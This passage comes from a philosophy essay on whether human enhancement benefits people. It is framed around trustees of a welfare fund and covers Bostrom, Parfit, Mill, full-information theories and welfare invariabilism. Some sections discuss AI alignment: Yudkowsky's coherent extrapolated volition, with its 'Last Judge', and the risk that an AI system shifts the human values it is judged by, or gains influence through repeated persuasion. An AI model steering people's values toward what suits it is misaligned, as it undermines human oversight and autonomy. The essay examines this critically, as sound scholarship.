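The conditions help to answer Agar's comparison with dementia, which is bad however slowly it comes on. Even gradual dementia fails the other conditions, because it takes away memories and abilities. A slow pace helps only by giving the person time to get used to each change and to stop before the next. It is not always obvious what counts as an addition. A sharper mind might make old pleasures dull, so that the person loses something even though nobody removed it. Bostrom replies that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. Many can, but some musicians find that training spoils simple music for them.

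His best argument compares enhancement to growing up. An adult has far greater cognitive capacities than an infant, remembers nothing of infancy and can no longer pick up a language without an accent. If identity survives those changes, it can survive equally large ones later. If it does not, then losing identity in this strict sense is no misfortune, because nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. The same reply applies to the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not preserve a person's identity for so long. Small children have no plans for their forties, and that does not make it undesirable for them to live that long.

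Still, becoming posthuman differs from growing up in that an adult, unlike an infant, may have built her life around projects she would have to abandon. Bostrom recognises this in the case of a Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife. One of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman, and his devotion to her might make the change bad for him even if it improved his health or understanding. Bostrom regards such people as exceptions, since he thinks most of us could carry out our commitments better with greater powers. The size of the change matters as well. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligent AI's intelligence might exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds a beetle's, and Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, applies this comparison to posthumans. Growing up is a much smaller change, and it is hard to see what a beetle would gain by becoming human.

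Parfit thought that questions of this kind put too much weight on identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a woman's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. They cannot both be her, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So she has not strictly survived, yet what has happened to her does not seem nearly as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity. This continuity consists of overlapping links of memory, intention and character between a person now and someone later.

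Those links can be many or few. For option C, the trustees can therefore ask how much of the applicant's mental life continues in the enhanced person, instead of whether she is "really" the one who applied for the money. This helps Bostrom, because a break in strict identity would no longer defeat his claim that people could benefit. But it is also compatible with Agar's position, because if the links are very weak, the applicant has less of the ordinary self-interested reason to want the posthuman's happiness, much as she has less reason to want a stranger's.

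Some critics suspect a more basic problem than identity. They say it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, because each plant flourishes in its own way. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests based on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. Humans need sleep, but that is no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need. His answer leaves open whether one theory of welfare fits every kind of being, but it shows that a need that depends on our present bodies cannot, by itself, count against altering them.

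### Transforming people and replacing them

In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, everyone now alive dies painlessly and is replaced by the same number of similar people, whose lives go just as well. If the charter covered only the total amount of human welfare, the trustees would have no reason to regret this. Yet almost everyone would call it the worst thing that had ever happened, which suggests that a commitment to human welfare is partly a commitment to particular people.

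People who die and are replaced by posthumans with wonderful lives gain nothing from the replacement, even if it confirms that posthuman lives can be very good. A trustee who wants the fund to keep serving people as they change must therefore reject any version of option C that destroys one mind and builds a better one from the remains. He should also be wary of a procedure that keeps the body alive but preserves almost none of Parfit's links, since it comes close to killing the applicant.

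Descendants need a different argument, because they are always new people. Generations normally replace each other without anyone being killed, and most of us do not think of our great-grandchildren as outsiders because they are new. Parentage, upbringing and a shared history tie us to them, and none of these requires them to have minds like ours. It would be odd to accept a great-grandchild as family but exclude her from the fund because she can hear harmonies that we cannot.

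The non-identity problem, which Vaccari mentions in a note, complicates the claim that enhancement *benefits* descendants. Choices about reproduction affect which people come to exist. Parents who select one embryo over another have not made any child better off, because the child they selected would otherwise never have existed. The trustees can avoid the problem by helping descendants once they exist, whatever their parents chose.

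Free choices could also leave no baseline humans. Rubin (2009) objects that the transhumanist belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction", and he sees something nihilistic in supporting many ways of not being human over being human. On the view in this section, such an outcome need not be a failure. If every baseline human either chose to change or died of old age after raising enhanced children, nobody would have suffered what the victims in the replacement case suffer. But a trustee who shares G. A. Cohen's attachment to valuable things that already exist would still count the disappearance of baseline humans as a loss.

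Supporters of enhancement do not have to welcome every possible descendant. In the Hughes and Bostrom correspondence, James Hughes asks whether posthumans should be free to remove all their fellow-feeling for mere humans. He thinks our descendants should keep the capacity for solidarity and egalitarianism, and that this limits how far they may change. The condition is sensible because, without it, the commitment may end up covering descendants who do not care about unenhanced humans.

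### Whether posthumanity is too vague to be a reason

Vaccari doubts that any of this gives us a reason to pursue posthumanity. He argues that to recommend it as better, we must be able to imagine posthumans as people like us, and we must share enough values to predict where enhancement will lead. He thinks neither condition is met. A posthuman future would result from countless separate decisions, made for different and often conflicting reasons. People who favour it therefore do not know what they are favouring, and he thinks an unknown outcome cannot give them a reason to pursue it. He quotes Agar, who compares Bostrom to a home buyer willing to buy "sight unseen".

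Vaccari adds that greater capacities do not reliably produce better lives. He borrows the case of Cynthia, whose remarkable empathy could have made her a fine social worker. Instead, she is a con artist who uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retired people. Bostrom compares capacities to money or health, which normally improve a life but sometimes ruin one. To say what is normal for posthumans, he has to make the large assumption that their society would suit them as well as ours suits us.

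The objection is strongest against posthumanity as a goal for the whole species. It is weaker against Bostrom's claims, which concern what *some* posthuman lives could be like and how *most* people could benefit. People also have reasons to prepare for things they cannot describe. Parents save for a child's education before they know what she will want to study, because education tends to help whatever she chooses. That sort of reason supports keeping options open and trying things on a small scale, but it would not persuade a careful buyer to buy the house. Vaccari ends by recommending that we judge enhancements case by case, and he quotes Bostrom and Savulescu recommending the same. The trustees face much less of this vagueness because they can visit posthumans and ask how their lives are going.

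The philosopher David Roden, author of *Posthuman Life* (2014), argues that someone committed to developing human capacities cannot treat remaining human as an overriding concern. Suppose a teacher values reason and imagination for their own sake and wants her pupils to develop them as far as possible. If the next improvement would take a pupil beyond the human range, her reasons for welcoming the previous one still apply. To stop there, she would have to care more about keeping the pupil human than about the capacities she set out to develop. Transhumanists make a similar appeal to the humanist tradition. Porter quotes Max More, a leading transhumanist writer, as saying that humanists rely on education and culture to improve human nature, while transhumanists want to use technology as well.

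A humanist could reply with an argument from Susan Levin, which Porter summarises. According to Levin, ancient philosophers treated ideals as guides that people approach but never reach. Aristotle's highest ideal was the ceaseless self-contemplation of a god, and a human who achieved it would no longer be human. The teacher could likewise want her pupils to develop as far as humans can and no further. This position is consistent, but the teacher still has to explain why the limit matters, and she may have to use an explanation from Agar, such as that some goods depend on human limits. Roden's conclusion is compatible with this, since something can matter without being overriding.

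His argument also removes an obstacle to becoming posthuman without showing that anyone would be better off. Vaccari reports that Roden takes seriously the possibility that posthuman experience would be too unlike ours to compare. If so, the teacher would have neither a principled reason to forbid the next step nor a good reason to recommend it.

### How this trustee would spend the money

The trustee would treat option B as a proper use of the fund, because its recipients are people and the music is good for them. But that doesn't give them priority. Vaccari repeats the political theorist Langdon Winner's retort to enthusiasts for better genes and electronic implants: "what about potable water?" If enhanced and unenhanced people have the same moral status, the trustee has to compare a new concert hall with clean water by how much good each would do. Water will usually do more good while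 anyone still lacks it. Once everyone has the basics, the comparison gets harder, and Bostrom allows that some pairs of lives may be too different to rank.

For option C, he would start with projects that extend healthy life, because most people already want to stay well and treating ageing doesn't change their memories or character. He would pay for cognitive enhancement in small steps, each of which the recipient could refuse, and he would look for signs that she wanted its benefits before anyone altered her desires. He would reject applicants like the devoted Mr Bloggs and any procedure that amounted to replacement. Children born enhanced would qualify for help from birth.

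The trustee would also have to consider how his grants affected people who never applied. Vaccari cites the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who imagines a hundred people in identical situations competing for a fixed supply of something, such as jobs. If fifty of them enhance, they take a larger share, and the other fifty must enhance too or fall behind. A voluntary programme could therefore leave half the group with little choice. Bostrom favours enhancements that also benefit people other than the recipient, and the trustee could give those priority. Resistance to an infectious disease also protects the recipient's neighbours, whereas better performance at job interviews helps the recipient partly by lowering other applicants' chances.

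## The view that later, wiser minds should decide what welfare is

A third trustee thinks neither of her colleagues is well placed to say what counts as a benefit. Well into the twentieth century, many doctors believed newborns could not feel pain, and some operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. If the founders had written the medical opinion of such a period into their charter, the fund would have had to follow it even after people knew better. They wrote "welfare" instead, so the trustees can act on whatever people have since learned about what makes lives go well.

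The trustee expects people to discover more mistakes, including mistakes about what is worth wanting. Some of them will reason better than the founders did and will have lived in ways the founders could only imagine. It seems arrogant to overrule them in advance. A patient who knows little medicine lets a doctor choose the drug for much the same reason. But doctor and patient usually agree about what health is, whereas the trustee wants later people to decide what the fund's goal is.

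She could do so in three ways. She could go by what later people actually approve of, or by what people would approve of under ideal conditions, such as full knowledge and clear thinking, even if nobody ever meets them. Or she could wait for the results of a deliberately long process of reflection. The answers may differ, since a generation that grew up on propaganda may approve of a life that none of its members would choose if they knew the alternatives.

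### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill ranks two pleasures by the preferences of actual people who have experienced both. All or almost all of them must clearly prefer one, and not out of a feeling of moral obligation. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought these people would accept considerable discontent to keep the pleasures that use their higher faculties. He concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, even if the pig disagrees, because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

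Enhanced people who remember their unenhanced lives appear to know both sides, which puts baseline humans in the pig's position. But Mill also required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure. A man who remembers playing hide-and-seek but can no longer enjoy it as a six-year-old does is a poor judge of how much fun it is for the child, and an enhanced woman who now finds Mozart thin may have the same difficulty. Mill thought that people who care about noble things in their youth and later sink into idleness have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, so their choice doesn't count against those pleasures. By the same rule, people who have lost the capacity for ordinary pleasures cannot rank them, and people born enhanced may never have had it.

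The test also compares pleasures rather than whole lives. The enhanced woman may be right that her new music is better and still have a worse life than before, because she has drifted away from the friends she used to go to concerts with.

### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts replace Mill's judges with a hypothetical one. They grew out of a problem for desire theories of welfare. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates the problem with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. A desire theorist can say that what counts is the desire she would have if she knew.

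This keeps her welfare connected to her own motives. Loeb (1995) explains the appeal in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. If a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be puzzling why she should care about it. Our trustee likes the approach for a similar reason. It lets her appeal to greater wisdom without imposing a stranger's values on anyone.

Richard Brandt gave one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant available information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Nobody tells the person what to value. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear just by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. By "available" information Brandt means roughly the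 science and public evidence of the person's own time. According to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of this debate, Loeb objects that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on the period they live in. The limit would also disappoint our trustee, because it would tie the founders' good to the science of their time.

Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser, who is the person's own fully informed self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why an adviser is necessary by describing an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self wants to tackle a hard mathematical problem, but we learn very little from this about what would be good for the labourer. Railton instead asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want. He defines a person's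 good as what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality (the choice of means to his ends). David Lewis's theory of value, which Bostrom used to argue for enhancement, is similar but has no separate adviser.

### Whether one person could know all the lives

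To compare a baseline life with an enhanced one, the adviser apparently needs to know what it is like to live each. Rosati (1995) describes the wish to evaluate our options from outside the lives they would give us. She and David Sobel both doubt that an adviser could occupy such a position, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable.

Sobel considers two ways the adviser might get the necessary experience. In the serial version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all, but then she cannot experience each life as its owner would. If she arrives at the orphan's monastery with memories of a hundred other lives, she will never find out what it is like to have known nothing else. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She has then lived the orphan's life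 as he lives it, but because each life came with its own tastes, her verdicts conflict, and she still has to decide which to trust.

Rosati makes a similar argument, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" changes them, because each life cultivates sensibilities that the other suppresses. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that an account of welfare could give the adviser everything the person is *capable* of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Gwern similarly replies that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser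 who never makes a mistake. People compare very different lives, imperfectly, when they choose careers or decide whether to have children.

These replies defend the theory well for most human choices, but much less well for enhancement. A baseline human cannot know what the music in option B is like. An adviser limited to what that human can know could tell him nothing about it, and an adviser who knew more would need the posthuman capacities that make the comparison so difficult. The theory therefore gives the least guidance on the choice the trustee wanted it for.

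Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations these accounts remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Agar's similar worry about chess players also applies to judges. Someone who could live every possible life might not understand how much it matters to most people that they get only one.

### An adviser who has been an angel

Bostrom opens his 2008 paper with the philosopher George Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was like to be an angel for an hour, we would return to this world, even to its brightest throne, with more loathing than we would now feel on descending into a dungeon or a tomb. Bostrom uses the remark to suggest how good a posthuman life might be, but it also suggests that an angel would make a bad adviser. Sobel raises the possibility that a fully informed self would despise its ordinary counterpart and wish it dead. Gwern dismisses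 this as anthropomorphism, because an ideal judge need not react as a human would. That is a fair answer for an ideal judge, but the trustees' advisers would be enhanced people, some of whom used to be ordinary.

Dreading a return to ordinary life does not prove that ordinary life is bad for those who never left it. A concert pianist who loses the use of her hands may find every day painful, while her neighbours, who never played, are happy. Railton's adviser is supposed to allow for this, because her task is to say what the person still living the ordinary life should want, not whether she would like to return to it herself.

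Shemmer argues against this reply that the adviser has no standard for giving the advice. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wish shows what would suit John, not what would be good for the neighbour, and an informed self and an ordinary self may also have different goals. If the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the ordinary self, we would conclude that he was perverse, not that hard work was good for the ordinary self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent to someone means aiming at his well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain. A rule that the adviser should recommend whatever he enjoys, except what the ordinary self wouldn't enjoy, also relies on notions that the theory was supposed to explain.

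Shemmer then tries requiring that the advice be reasonable and, at least in principle, justifiable to the person who gets it. If that person cannot follow the justification, someone they reasonably trust must be able to. In one of his cases, an informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and now wants his ordinary self to convert too. The advice fails because the ordinary self has no reason to convert. Shemmer thinks this approach leads to the only coherent and determinate version of Railton's view, but he argues that the result no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

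The requirement is still useful as a rule for the fund. An applicant for option C may not understand why enhanced people recommend it, but her sister, who had the procedure last year, may be able to vouch for their reasons. The applicant's own judgement then has some influence, because she decides whom to trust.

Rosati also objects that people may not care what their informed selves want. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathise with the friends to grasp how much this hurts them, and so presumably recommends more tact. If the woman has no empathy, the advice may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it. Beaulieu's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If the woman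 wishes she were kinder, the advice appeals to something she cares about. An applicant who has always longed to understand mathematics has a similar reason to listen to an enhanced mathematician, but this reply gives applicants without that longing no reason to listen.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extends this kind of idealisation to all of humanity. He was describing what a superintelligent AI should be designed to do, and he didn't trust any programmers, himself included, to write down the right moral principles. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision but not his "volition". In harder cases, a person's volition has to be extrapolated by predicting what he would want after various improvements to his mind.

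Yudkowsky describes the improvements in terms he admits are poetic. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". To illustrate the third condition, he imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would follow the wishes of the person Fred hopes to become, so the murder would not be part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the fourth condition because people influence one another, so the AI should not predict how each would develop alone.

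The AI would then look for agreement among the extrapolated people's wishes, which Yudkowsky calls "coherence". This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He wants the AI to act less readily where a person's future wishes are hard to predict ("spread"), contradict themselves ("muddle"), or would be hard to explain to that person today ("distance"). These problems should weaken a recommendation much more than a warning. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

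The trustee could apply the same rule to her enhanced advisers. If they warn her against a procedure for reasons that no baseline human can follow, she should probably hold off. If they urge her to pay for one, she should expect reasons that the applicant or someone the applicant trusts can understand. The rule is less cautious than it looks when inaction is dangerous, since people would die if she followed a mistaken warning against treating ageing. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky doubts whether such rules belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make the design too hard to replace with a better one.

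Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition as a replaceable starting point, whose main task would be to find out what procedure humanity would prefer to it. He denies that its results would have any moral authority, and says he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match them. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. The judge's job would be difficult because even a good future might look horrifying. Much about the America of 2000, including interracial marriage, would have horrified Americans in 1800, and Yudkowsky is certain that something in our own future would horrify us however well things went.

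The procedure does not guarantee that baseline humans will keep anything they value. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity cohered around selfish wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He saw no way to rule this out without letting the programmers decide the outcome. He also worries about infants. The idea that a baby is supposed to become an adult human comes from its genes and parents, not from its mind at six months, so an AI that extrapolated the baby's mind in isolation might produce a kind of super-infant. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of enhancement as growing up, because a baseline adult may have no more idea than the baby of how his mind should develop, and the AI would then have to get that idea from somebody else.

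Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this kind of guessing to humans, because he thinks they are too unreliable at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks his friends should accept his decision. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. The trustees are human, so they can't cite him to justify giving an applicant something she has refused.

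### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people should do the thinking themselves and take as long as they need. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that once humanity is reasonably safe from extinction, it should enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible. Most people would get on with their lives meanwhile. Ord hopes the process would find the true answer, if moral questions have one, or else the answer that ideal reflection would converge on. If people still disagreed, they would look for the best compromise.

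This avoids some of the difficulties with an adviser. Nobody has to live every possible life or simulate anyone's improved mind, and people can check one another's arguments as they go. But the process needs protection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill notes the paradox that to stop any one set of values from taking over permanently, we may have to make some institutions and ideas permanent, such as those that protect free debate. Whoever chooses these will influence the conclusions people reach.

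If the rules of the long reflection prohibit radical enhancement because it is irreversible, the participants will have to judge posthuman lives that none of them has lived. If the rules allow it, the people who finish the reflection may not share the standards of those who began it, and some of that change may result from the enhancement itself rather than from argument. Reversible enhancement, if it could be developed, would avoid this dilemma.

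The fund would also have to decide what to do with its money while it waits. People who are ill now will be dead before the reflection ends, and treating them hardly limits what anyone can decide later. The trustee can therefore keep paying for option A without going against her principles. Paying to enhance most of the population would be harder to justify, since it would change who takes part in the reflection.

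### Letting each generation decide

If nobody can organise a long reflection, the trustee can fall back on actual approval and let the people alive at each time decide what counts as their welfare. This treats every generation alike, and nobody has to guess what imaginary people would think. An AI system could follow the same rule by continually learning what people want and adjusting as they change.

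The danger is that people might approve every step and still end up with values that hardly anyone at the start would have accepted. One generation might remove a tendency to violence, the next might decide that grief is pointless, and a later one might see no use for strong attachments to particular people. Culture has always changed people's values, but an inherited tendency to love one's own children has survived every change so far. Once people can alter such tendencies too, nothing obvious limits how much their values can change.

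Whoever serves the population may also influence how its values change. If the trustees must give people what they want, they can succeed by making people want something easy to provide. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the general problem "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. We cannot solve this by preventing all influence, because every teacher and friend has some. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor obstruct the legitimate ones. That seems right, but it means that people's actual approval is not enough and we also need to know how they came to approve.

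Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, go further and recommend that humans and AI systems shape their values together. They think that imposing human values on a superintelligence is not enough, and that human values must also adapt as the AI develops. As a safeguard, they want the ultimate decisions to remain centred on humans. This would protect people from being overruled, but it offers less protection against persuasion, because human decision-makers may just confirm the AI's influence if it has helped to shape what they value. The proposal needs a way to tell whether people have learned something from the AI or merely given in to its repeated persuasion.

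### Whose values come first

Ideal conditions are supposed to make that distinction, but someone has to specify them. David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's summary, asks why a theory based on people's attitudes should idealise those attitudes at all. A watch's battery needs to be charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why her better-informed desires should have more authority than her actual ones.

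A desire theorist can answer that the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and that more information would show her what she would actually get. This justifies correcting her facts, but not giving her a larger emotional range, a quicker mind or a kinder character, and the adviser who compares posthuman lives needs at least some of these. We can call them improvements only if we already have some idea of what makes a better judge.

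Yudkowsky recognises the circularity. He says you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that wiser self choose the next definition. He says this wouldn't work for an invented word like "flongy", because you can't ask what definition you would choose if you were flongier. He insists that the process start from people as they are now. He also accepts that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind, as long as the result is a nice place to live. The trustees disagree about what makes a place nice, so they can't be as relaxed about where the process ends.

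Suppose a baseline man who cares most about being close to his family gets the chance to improve himself. He becomes more patient and remembers what his children tell him, and his improved self wants more of the same. An enhanced woman starts out caring most about complexity, and each improvement makes her want it more. Both might end up wise, well informed and entirely satisfied with how they got there, and still give the fund opposite advice. More reflection might lead them to agree, but that isn't guaranteed. The trustees could try to settle this through a fair procedure that gives both of them a voice. Großmann considers a similar proposal for AI and finds it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but he points out that we would then have to define a fair process.

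The third trustee therefore has to make a choice she hoped to leave to wiser minds, because she can't defer to them until she has decided whose wisdom counts. She can start from the founders' values, as the first trustee would, or from the values of everyone now alive, including the enhanced. She has some reason to prefer the second option, since these people will live with the results.

Her view does give her one project that her colleagues might overlook. She could pay a few volunteers to undergo a reversible enhancement, spend some months with the new music, and then have the enhancement reversed. If they could still enjoy both kinds of life after doing this several times, they would be about as close to Mill's competent judges as anyone could be. She would want to hear from those who chose to stay ordinary as well as those who asked to be enhanced again.

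## Does gaining a new mental capacity change what is good for someone?

Volunteers whose enhancement had been reversed could tell the trustees a great deal about what it was like. The trustees would still need a standard for judging welfare from those reports, and the right standard may differ between enhanced and ordinary lives. If it does, a charter's promise of "welfare" means one thing for a woman before her operation and another afterwards. Otherwise, enhancement changes only how well people do by the same standard.

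Invariabilism is the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that can fare well or badly. Variabilists deny this. In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) grants that variabilism is the natural first thought, because such beings differ so much in their natures and capacities, but he argues for invariabilism. Invariabilists can accept that different creatures enjoy different things. *Prudential Perfectionism* begins with a philosopher who wants successful projects and good relationships and a cat that wants to play and catch birds. A hedonist can say that each of these things is good for the one who enjoys it, and for the same reason. Likewise, the music in option B could be good for enhanced people and useless to everyone else under a single theory. A variabilist, by contrast, might say that pleasure is what makes a cat's life go well but not a philosopher's.

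Frugé's *Structuring Wellbeing* reports two of Lin's reasons for preferring a single theory of welfare for all beings. A single theory is simpler, and nobody has given a good explanation of why a theory should be true of some beings and false of others. Simplicity can only decide between theories that are otherwise equally good. The second reason is more serious, and a difference in mental capacity looks like the obvious candidate for the missing explanation.

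### Fletcher's case against invariabilism

Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, uses "invariabilism" for a different claim, that anything good in itself for someone in one context must be good in every other context. He thinks most familiar theories assume this, and that many of their problems come from it. Hedonists have to say that a terrorist benefits from the pleasure he takes in bombing a playground. Anyone who lists knowledge as a good has to say that a prisoner who has spent his whole life in solitary misery benefits, at least slightly, if he learns from a note just before he dies that gorillas can't swim.

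Enhancement could make this last problem worse. Fletcher's example of a fact not worth knowing is the number of black pens in the Pentagon. Someone with a vastly improved memory could learn the number of pens in every office in the world, and if each fact did her a tiny amount of good, the total might be enormous.

One could reply that only knowledge of important truths belongs on the list. Fletcher answers that this confuses what benefits someone with the conditions under which it does so. He also doubts that even knowing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would improve the life of someone incredibly destitute. He would rather ask separately which things can make a life better and when they do. His deliberately simple example is a theory on which only pleasure can make a life better, and it does so unless it depends on a false belief, is malicious, or comes from doing something base.

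That theory could be true of every being with a mind, so a person can agree with both Fletcher and Lin. It also shows how a new capacity might matter even if the theory stays the same. A newborn has no false beliefs, so none of its pleasures can depend on one. Once the child can form beliefs, some of its pleasures may stop counting. Enhanced people might likewise become able to make kinds of mistakes that baseline humans can't.

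### A capacity that nobody has used yet

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin uses infants to test whether capacities can explain variabilism. Lin sorts theories by how much they require of a mind, and calls hedonism simple because a being needs only the capacity for pleasure to have positive welfare. A sophisticated theory requires more. One example is the view that things are good for you only if you value them, where valuing something includes believing that it is good. Newborns can't do this, yet some of them are clearly doing well, so the theory is false of newborns. Its defenders have to say that it is true only of people who can value things.

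Lin then asks us to follow one infant, Baby, as he grows up:

1. Baby can fare well before he can value anything, so a simple theory such as hedonism is true of him.
2. If a sophisticated theory is true of adults, it must become true of Baby at some point, presumably when he gains the capacity to value things.
3. Suppose he has plenty of pleasure and hardly any pain, and that this stays the same after he gains the capacity. Suppose also that he doesn't use the capacity for a while, so he values nothing.
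4. According to the sophisticated theory, nothing is good for him during that time, and his welfare is zero at best.
5. It is implausible that his welfare could fall from very high to zero simply because he gained a capacity.
6. So we should not think that the sophisticated theory is true of adults either.

Lin does not discuss enhancement here, so the following extension is not his. Suppose an operation gives a woman the ability to hold her whole life in mind at once and judge how each part fits with the rest. Suppose also that a proposed theory says things are good or bad for people with this ability only if those people have judged them in this way. Before the operation, the woman's pleasures add up to 8 and her pains to 1, so her welfare under hedonism is 7. Afterwards, she doesn't use her new ability for a month. Her breakfast tastes the same and her knee aches as much as before, but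 under the proposed theory her welfare has dropped to 0.

The same theory implies that a surgeon could raise a patient's welfare without relieving any of his pain. A patient with pleasures of 1 and pains of 8 starts with a welfare of −7. If the surgeon gives him the new ability, his welfare is 0 until he uses it, although he hurts just as much. This is even harder to believe than the woman's loss.

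In one respect the argument works better for enhancement than for infancy. A child probably develops the capacity to value things by valuing them, so it is somewhat artificial to imagine that Baby has the capacity before using it. An operation, however, could give someone the complete capacity overnight. But the argument affects only theories on which having any welfare at all requires the new capacity, so it doesn't show that new capacities bring no new goods.

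### Three replies for the variabilist

A variabilist could say that the new standard takes over gradually. The woman's welfare would be 3.5 when the new standard has half the weight and 0 when it has all the weight. This avoids a sudden drop, but she still ends up at 0 without feeling any different. A better version would let the weight depend on how much she uses the capacity, so that she stays at 7 until she starts using it. But then having the capacity changes nothing by itself, and a woman who never used it would keep the old standard all her life.

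Alternatively, simple goods could keep counting alongside the new ones. The woman's welfare would still be 7 on the morning after the operation, and it would rise to 11 if her new ability later brought her goods worth 4. This is plausible, but it doesn't require variabilism, because a single list containing pleasure and the new goods could be true of everyone, even though baseline humans could never have some of the things on it. Lin counts such a list as a simple theory, because pleasure alone is enough to give someone positive welfare. A variabilist who wants the standard itself to change could say that ordinary pleasures and pains count for only half as much in people who are capable of more. The woman's welfare would then fall to 3.5 overnight, and Lin could ask what explains the loss.

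Frugé argues that the structure of welfare is the same for everyone, while the particular goods differ. He compares welfare to a statue. Shaped clay makes up a statue only because a sculptor intended it to. Similarly, friendship may make someone's life better, and the fact that she values it explains why it does. Frugé thinks this kind of explanation applies to every being that has welfare. A cat can value a full stomach but not free jazz, while the saxophonist Ornette Coleman could value free jazz, so different things are good for them. He takes valuing to be a basic way of experiencing things as good or bad for oneself. It requires no beliefs about value, and he finds it plausible that infants and dogs can do it.

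On this view, the woman's welfare stays at 7 if she goes on valuing her ordinary comforts, and changes when she starts to value other things. Frugé accepts that the change could be radical, since someone who wants knowledge, achievement or love can be helped and harmed in more ways than someone who wants only warmth and food. This is the best of the three replies, because it explains the change in the woman's welfare by a change in her own concerns. But it makes what is good for her depend heavily on what the operation does to those concerns. Frugé counts only what a person "really" values, which excludes values based on false beliefs or irrationality. A surgeon might still make her stop caring about her family while leaving her beliefs and reasoning intact, and it would be odd to conclude that time with them was no longer good for her.

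If one theory holds for everyone, the trustee who wants to include enhanced people can compare the options on a single scale, though he may not like all the results. Tomlin argues in *Saplings or Caterpillars* that if we measure children's well-being by the same standards as adults', children are worse off than adults. If the list of goods includes some that only enhanced people can have, baseline humans may also come out worse off than their enhanced neighbours, however contented they are. That could be a reason to spend more on baseline humans, perhaps through option C.

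The trustee who judges by present-day standards can also accept a single theory of welfare, but then she has to treat species relativism as a claim about which things benefit different beings, not about what a benefit is. A single theory would make the discoveries of wiser minds more useful to her colleague who defers to them. If those minds found the true theory, it would also be true of baseline humans, and so useful in planning option A.

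Under variabilism, the trustees would have trouble measuring welfare, because they would need to know whether a 7 for a baseline human was as good as a 7 for an enhanced one. For option C, they would need to know this even to compare the same person before and after the operation.

### Theories that tie welfare to a kind

Perfectionists offer an explanation of why different things are good for different beings. *Prudential Perfectionism* summarises their view as the claim that the good for an x is to flourish *as* an x, by developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of an x. The formula applies to every being, but what counts as flourishing depends on the kind of being it is.

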